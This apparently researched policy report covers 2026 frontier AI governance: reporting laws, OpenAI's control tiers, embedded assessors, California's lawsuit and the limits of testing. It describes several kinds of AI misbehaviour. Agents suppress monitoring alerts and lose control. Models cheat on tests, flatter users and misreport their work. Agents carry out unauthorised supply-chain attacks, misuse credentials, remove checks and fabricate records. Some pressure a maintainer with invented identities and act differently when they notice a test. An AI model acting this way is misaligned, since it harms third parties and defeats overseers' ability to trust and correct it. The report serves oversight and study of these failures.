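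New York's RAISE Act, as amended, covers mostly the same developers but gives them less time to report an incident. The table compares the two state laws with the European rules.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Large developers, also with revenue above $500 million |
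| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |
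| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of up to €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a single violation.

The laws also differ on what counts as an incident. In California, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. If someone stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer might have to tell the European authorities within days but have no duty to report it under SB 53.

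### How OpenAI turns the duties into thresholds and controls

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's Code. The company keeps its older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which it says sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. But the newer framework has a much lower threshold for harm. It covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

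The legal framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI is still researching how to assess manipulation and has not set proper tiers for it. It thinks monitoring after release works better against political influence campaigns than testing before release, presumably because it is hard to tell from a single persuasive message whether it belongs to a campaign.

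The tiers for loss of control depend on both how capable a model is and how well it can conceal what it does. A Tier 1 model can complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted situations. A Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert and can reliably avoid detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control. OpenAI calls most of this exploratory. But if the tiers are roughly right, a developer would need other safeguards ready before a model reached Tier 2, because it could no longer depend on monitoring the model's reasoning.

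To place a model in a tier, OpenAI starts with automated evaluations. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, so the company also considers evidence from experts, red teams and outside evaluators. It treats a test result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may assume that the model has.

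OpenAI then estimates the risk that remains after safeguards. If the risk is too high, the company must add more safeguards or withhold the model. If it is acceptable, the company records why, and what foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. For example, OpenAI might accept a model's risk because the model can't use certain company systems, and would have to reconsider if it later gave the model access to them.

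Model reports also need to stay current. For its most capable models in the EU, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report, and it reassesses the model after a serious incident or a material change. It considers the six-monthly update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, but customers may keep using the older model long after the new one is released.

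OpenAI's security controls follow the headings of the Code. The company encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, and requires multi-party approval for access. It limits how fast authorised staff can query the model's parameters through an interface. Under "insider threats", it lists employee screening and, like the Code, includes measures against the model itself. It runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default.

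OpenAI does not state in the published framework which attackers these controls should stop. It does list certifications and audits, including SOC 2 Type II, a standard report in which an outside auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. These audits are useful evidence that the company follows its procedures, but they provide much less evidence about whether those procedures would stop a well-funded foreign state.

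The framework also makes an Irish subsidiary legally responsible for compliance in the EU and a US company, OpenAI OpCo, responsible in California. OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes a list of material changes within 30 days of an update. Publishing the list would make it difficult to weaken a commitment unnoticed, although the company could still do so openly.

### What an auditor would need to see

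SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to commission an audit. The EU's Code calls for independent evaluators to help assess a model, with exceptions, such as when a provider can't find qualified ones. OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may" seek outside input.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something much closer to a financial audit. An independent auditor would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practices. The paper argues that publishing more documents would not be enough, because some details have to stay secret and others need an expert to interpret them.

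The auditor would examine the whole company, not only its models. It would interview staff and need access to the inside of the models, the training process, and records of safety decisions and how the company uses its computers. For example, a list of every service running a model could have helped an auditor notice that Anthropic's contractors were using a model without the biological weapons classifiers.

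Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mostly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and assesses risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

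At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything significant. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. For example, a company could show an auditor a real, well-protected set of servers while running the same model elsewhere. To detect this, the auditor would need a reliable way to account for all of the company's computers.

Audit conclusions should also expire when their assumptions no longer hold. A finding that a model can't reach the internet may become false within days if an engineer changes a setting. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated monitoring of things that change quickly, reviews after major releases and incidents, and periodic examinations of things that change more slowly, such as governance.

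Independence is harder to arrange, because the company under audit usually pays the auditor. The proposal includes disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. A supervisory body would oversee the auditors, modelled on the one for auditors of US public companies. Several contributors worked at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which might gain business from mandatory audits. These contributors would also know first-hand how little outsiders normally get to see.

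### The White House accord and OpenAI's four assessors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

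OpenAI had already made a stronger promise. On 12 September Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same, with "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of these principles, the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for a software flaw that criminals could exploit, but there is less reason to delay a finding that a company ignored its own rules.

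OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro reports that the company says the agreements also support its commitments under the accord. The table draws on the terms Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones, training data, records of flagged behaviour, and some researchers |
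| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its work, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents, and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

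Apollo has the most detailed public terms. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewarded models for undermining their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether models have behaved this way during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

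Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It has to establish the fact independently, for example from the system's records, or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report, but readers might not know what was left out.

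Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with more models and information on how test results affect release decisions. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

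### The dispute over access

Critics mainly object that this isn't the access Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two appear to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a serious complaint might well say nothing.

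METR's assessment is also narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR wrote in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is planned, but METR and OpenAI have not agreed on its scope.

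Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI also criticised the terms. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the July incident. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after seeing assessors negotiate for small improvements in access. The three have their own dispute with OpenAI, which apparently fired them on the grounds that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Mowshowitz argues that the firings, justified or not, could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors.

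OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Some limits on assessors' access have a reasonable security justification. RAND recommends reducing the number of people who can reach a model's weights, and every assessor with an employee's access is another person whom a spy could bribe or whose account a criminal could take over. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this risk, such as showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises. But security can't explain all of the restrictions, because an assessor doesn't need the weights to ask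 an engineer whether managers ignored a warning.

Assessors given more access would also need more time. The outside researchers who investigated the July incident spent six days in total at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said afterwards that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An assessor with access to all of OpenAI's Slack messages would have the same problem with even more material.

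The agreements probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. The assessors get considerable confidential information, but none will assess the company as a whole, and Mowshowitz notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The agreements focus on the models' behaviour and the safeguards around them, and no assessor's stated task is to find out whether a thief could steal the weights.

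Outside evaluators can have an effect even with limited access. NPR reports that a recent METR assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led to concern in the field and calls for new regulation.

### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, broke its own internal policies, and misled the public by claiming that it ran such tests in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring.

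According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the attorney general claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both laws are much older than language models, and neither requires the state to show that an incident meets SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. This may have made them attractive, since the July attack damaged computer systems and trust but isn't known to have injured anyone.

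The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly visits a forbidden website might count as a loss of control, and so might one that breaks into a government database.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His office says the company responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face, but in its published account OpenAI says its own monitoring raised the alert on 19 July. The company's internal records could settle this, and a court, unlike any of the four assessors, can order it to hand them over.

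*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The penalty could be far higher if the court counted every customer the company had misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

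OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would continue to work with the attorney general. Other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents, but that doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own controls.

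The case could also affect how much developers disclose voluntarily. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. A company that expects a state to use its disclosures against it has a reason to publish less, unless the law requires it to disclose. As of the filing, no court had ruled on either claim.

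## How deployment controls and security differ from pre-deployment testing

Laws, company frameworks and outside assessors rely heavily on tests that developers run before releasing a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that had done well in such tests, then withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it shelved a new model because of its test results.

The 2025 update changed GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took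 about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic model update passed pre-release testing. The automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

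The user trial was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of rating to the model's training signals. A model that has learned to please users will tend to get good ratings from them. OpenAI thinks the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

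Afterwards, the company began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them perfectly. It also gave more weight to hands-on testing, planned early trials with volunteers for some releases, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

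OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it after tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done and went beyond its authorised task without checking back. The model had also improved in some ways, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less inclined to give up when a task became hard. This improvement may be related to the fault, since persistence with seemingly impossible tasks also contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further.

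The tests worked better in 2026 partly because OpenAI was looking for the right fault. But in both cases, OpenAI protected people by controlling which version they could use. It replaced the first version on its servers after test results had falsely reassured it, and kept the second off the market when test results gave it a reason to act.

### Tests of capability, behaviour and safeguards

Developers and outside institutes run several kinds of tests before a release, and a good result in one doesn't make up for a bad result in another.

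| What the test examines | Question | Decision it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | What can the model do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it? | Which safeguards and how much security the model needs | Whether it would do this unasked, and whether the public could get it to |
| Behaviour | What does the model tend to do when it has a choice? | How much freedom and which tools to give it, or whether to withhold it | What a malicious user could make it do |
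| Safeguards | Can an attacker get past the refusals, filters and monitoring? | Whether to offer a dangerous model, and to whom | How well the safeguards resist new attacks, and what a thief could do with the weights |

A model's success on a capability test is stronger evidence than its failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much. A failure may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports on its blog that letting agents use more computing power changes their measured capability. A success can therefore justify stronger safeguards at once, but a failure justifies weaker ones only if the testers tried very hard to get the model to succeed.

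In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra found and combined flaws in a browser and in a hardened operating system. OpenAI therefore concluded that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that rating determined which safeguards it needed.

Testers need to check even successful runs, because the model may have cheated. AISI found that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models it checked in cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. A model that reaches the answer through a forbidden shortcut hasn't demonstrated the skill the testers wanted to measure, although it has revealed something about its behaviour.

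Behaviour tests for GPT-6.2 covered, for example, whether agents got around explicit refusals of permission, hid obstacles from users or obeyed unauthorised requests from other agents. Good results might justify letting an agent work on a company's code, but they would be much less reassuring about a user who wants to do harm or someone who steals the model and can retrain it.

Safeguard tests have to include the product around the model. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two security flaws, which they first thought were useless to attackers because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack on the model, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. A skilled attacker could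 have used it to take over the session and impersonate the user on websites. A software audit or a jailbreak test alone would probably have missed this attack.

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from August 2026, explicitly separates measuring from protecting. It lists five practices on three levels. Filtering data before training and training the model further afterwards apply to the model, while monitoring and access control apply to deployment. Pre-deployment evaluation is the only governance measure. It informs the conditions of release and the design of safeguards, and later helps refine them. This separation seems right, because an evaluation doesn't reduce risk unless someone acts on it. The paper covers extreme misuse by non-state actors, and its list has no separate entry for protecting model weights from theft.

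### Why some tests run with safeguards off

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in a simulation with the model's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. Astra carried out supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, even though the targets were outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally carried out these attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

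The 29.2% comes from a test in which AISI had turned off an important part of OpenAI's standard safeguards. Those safeguards are supposed to block this behaviour, so the figure doesn't describe the product on sale. Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, where a human supervisor could have said no. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result.

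The figure still gives some idea of how the model would behave if OpenAI's own staff ran it without those classifiers, or if the classifiers failed. It can also be used to compare models, and Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. AISI therefore thinks preventing harm may also require sandboxing and monitoring, though both could become less reliable as models improve.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute turns classifiers off to measure the most a model can do. If it left them on, a low score could mean either that the model is harmless or that it is dangerous but has good classifiers. These two models need very different security, because a thief could run the stolen model without the classifiers.

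AISI used the same approach for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

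The models can probably do more than this result shows, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human helper could all improve the score. A customer could probably do less with them. No security team was watching the network during the test, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's reminder that a real attacker would also face the developer's safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI responded that the public version has stricter limits, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian news report. The tested model and the public version have the same name, so they are easy to confuse.

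### A worked example of misuse risk

A simple formula separates what a capability test measures from what safeguards and security do. Let *t* be the chance that an attacker gets the weights, *s* the chance that the safeguards fail, and *c* the chance that the model's help is enough for the attacker to cause the harm. An attacker with the weights doesn't have to deal with the safeguards. An attacker without them, which has a chance of 1 − *t*, has to get past the safeguards first. The risk per attempt is therefore:

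*c*[(1 − *t*)*s* + *t*]

The numbers here are invented. If *t* is 0.05 and *s* is 0.01, the part in brackets is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05, or 0.0595. Theft accounts for 0.05 of this, or 84%, which would remain even if the safeguards were perfect. Halving the failure rate of the safeguards would cut the risk by 8%, while halving the chance of theft would cut it by 42%.

A capability test provides information only about *c*. If the test raised the developer's estimate of *c* from 0.1 to 0.2, the estimated risk would double from about 0.6% to 1.2% per attempt. The developer would have a good reason to improve its protection, but it couldn't tell from the test whether to spend the money on filters or on security. For an open-weight model, *t* is 1, so the bracketed term is also 1 and the developer's filters make no difference.

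Among other simplifications, the formula treats all attackers alike, although a foreign intelligence service might have a real chance of stealing the weights and a lone amateur almost none. If *t* were 0.0001 for the amateur and *s* stayed at 0.01, theft would make up only about 1% of the bracket, and halving *s* would cut the risk by nearly half. A developer worried mainly about amateurs should then work on its filters. This is one reason RAND's classes of attacker are useful even outside the security department.

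Attempts aren't independent either, because many people can use the same universal jailbreak until it stops working, or the same stolen model indefinitely. The value of *c* may also differ between the two routes, because a thief can retrain the model for the task, while some jailbreaks make it less capable. The formula doesn't cover the size of the harm or anything the model does on its own initiative.

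The largest practical problem is that nobody knows *t*. A developer can estimate *s* for known attacks by trying them, but it can't estimate *t* by having a foreign state repeatedly attempt theft. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers have begun to explore structured methods for estimating the remaining risk from safeguard tests. These methods account for how well the controls work together and how secure the surrounding infrastructure is, so they at least include theft.

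### Why test results may not hold after release

A test covers a sample of tasks, and people then use the model for other tasks. If a model answers 60% of a random selection of exam questions correctly, it will probably answer about 60% of the remaining questions from the same exam correctly. The score gives much less information about how the model will do in a different subject, and even less about how it will treat someone in distress. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

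The model also changes after release. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year, and each combined many small adjustments that the company had often tested separately. Such adjustments can produce a bad result in combination, and one of the lessons OpenAI drew was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

Added tools can matter as much as added training. A model that gives bad advice about deleting files does no damage until somebody follows the advice, but the same model can delete the files itself once it has access to the computer. A developer that tested the model as a chatbot would have to test it again as an agent. In December 2026 OpenAI was still working to extend its behaviour tests to longer interactions, realistic research work and more of the kinds of software in which its models run.

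Rare failures are hard to find in any test of reasonable size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. For example, if a model failed in 0.3% of conversations, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations would find no failures about one time in 20. The same rate would produce 30,000 failures a day on a service with ten million daily conversations. Test conversations also usually aren't a random sample of the conversations users will have.

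Models can also recognize when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported that this had become more common and could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before deployment. In one recent study, OpenAI found that models that often engaged in "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade them, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the reverse of the worry that a model will behave well during the test and badly afterwards.

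The models looked worse in the tests than they were, and OpenAI's experiments suggest this was partly because of how they interpreted the tests' purpose. For example, a model that treats a task as a hacking exercise might assume that the warnings are part of the puzzle. This error is better than the opposite one, but a developer can't count on it, since another test might lead another model to behave better than it would in real use. The scores were still useful for comparison because models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

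Developers can make tests more realistic, but models keep getting better at detecting inconsistencies. A test environment that seems real to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next. Developers therefore have to keep checking whether their old tests still predict how models behave in deployment, and each new model makes some of the work put into those tests obsolete.

### The case for testing

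Spending less on tests and protecting every model as well as possible would be wasteful, because strong filters cost money to run and block some legitimate work. It would make little sense to put one on a small model with very limited abilities. In the formula, the part in brackets hardly matters if *c* is close to zero, and a developer can only learn that *c* is close to zero by testing.

Testing also matters when the answer is unclear. Even Anthropic's precautionary use of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 rested partly on test results.

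Tests also show where a safeguard is weak. In October 2026, AISI examined whether removing dangerous material from the training data would protect open-weight protein models. It found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A developer that tested such a model only as released could have trusted the filtering far too much. Earlier that year, AISI introduced an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and the companies can now test their defences against it.

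Other people need the test results too. AISI found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Organisations can use this gap to estimate roughly how long they have to prepare. After the Zero Energy test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience and treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It also cautioned that the test didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

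Because testing has limits, a bad result is a much stronger reason to add protection than a good result is to reduce it. If a test shows that a model can break into a hardened network, the developer can act on that result even though the test was artificial. If a test shows no such ability, the developer should ask how hard the testers tried before removing any protection.

### Where testing and deployment overlap

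Testing and deployment overlap. The users who tried the GPT-4o update before launch were testing the model, but they were also getting real advice from it. The same applies to the volunteers in the early trials that OpenAI planned afterwards. A staged rollout limits the number of people exposed to a fault and lets the developer collect evidence about it. It works only if the developer measures the right thing and can withdraw the model, so it doesn't work for models whose weights have been published.

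Monitoring can be both a safeguard that stops an agent and a measurement that researchers study. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misbehaviour and uses that rate to decide whether to continue, change or pause the training. It also gives different models the same real conversations, with identifying details removed, and compares how the models continue them. This covers more of the models' ordinary work than invented tests do, although a model may still notice that it is being tested if simulated tools give inconsistent replies.

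Monitoring gives incomplete evidence, partly because OpenAI's staff use models in ways that customers may not. Safeguards that block an action also prevent the developer from seeing what the model would have done next. OpenAI therefore also uses agents as auditors, which repeatedly alter tasks and environments to look for bad behaviour. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that got in their way, and making up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. OpenAI hopes to make these audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases.

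Tests can cause the harm that safeguards are meant to prevent, as the evaluation that reached Hugging Face did. AISI had a similar incident later that month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with the models' classifiers off and access to the live internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

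In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools, and the instructions listed several systems as out of scope but did not explain what the agents could do online, according to OpenAI. No agent had broken out of its sandbox. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples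 of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents".

AISI responded with the kinds of control that developers use in deployment. It now requires a specific justification for internet access, and it began introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a test. It also added checks that each task has a permitted solution. Mathur notes that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. This kept the models away from other people's systems, but it also prevented them from downloading tools that a real attacker could use, so the test may have given a less complete measure of what they can do.
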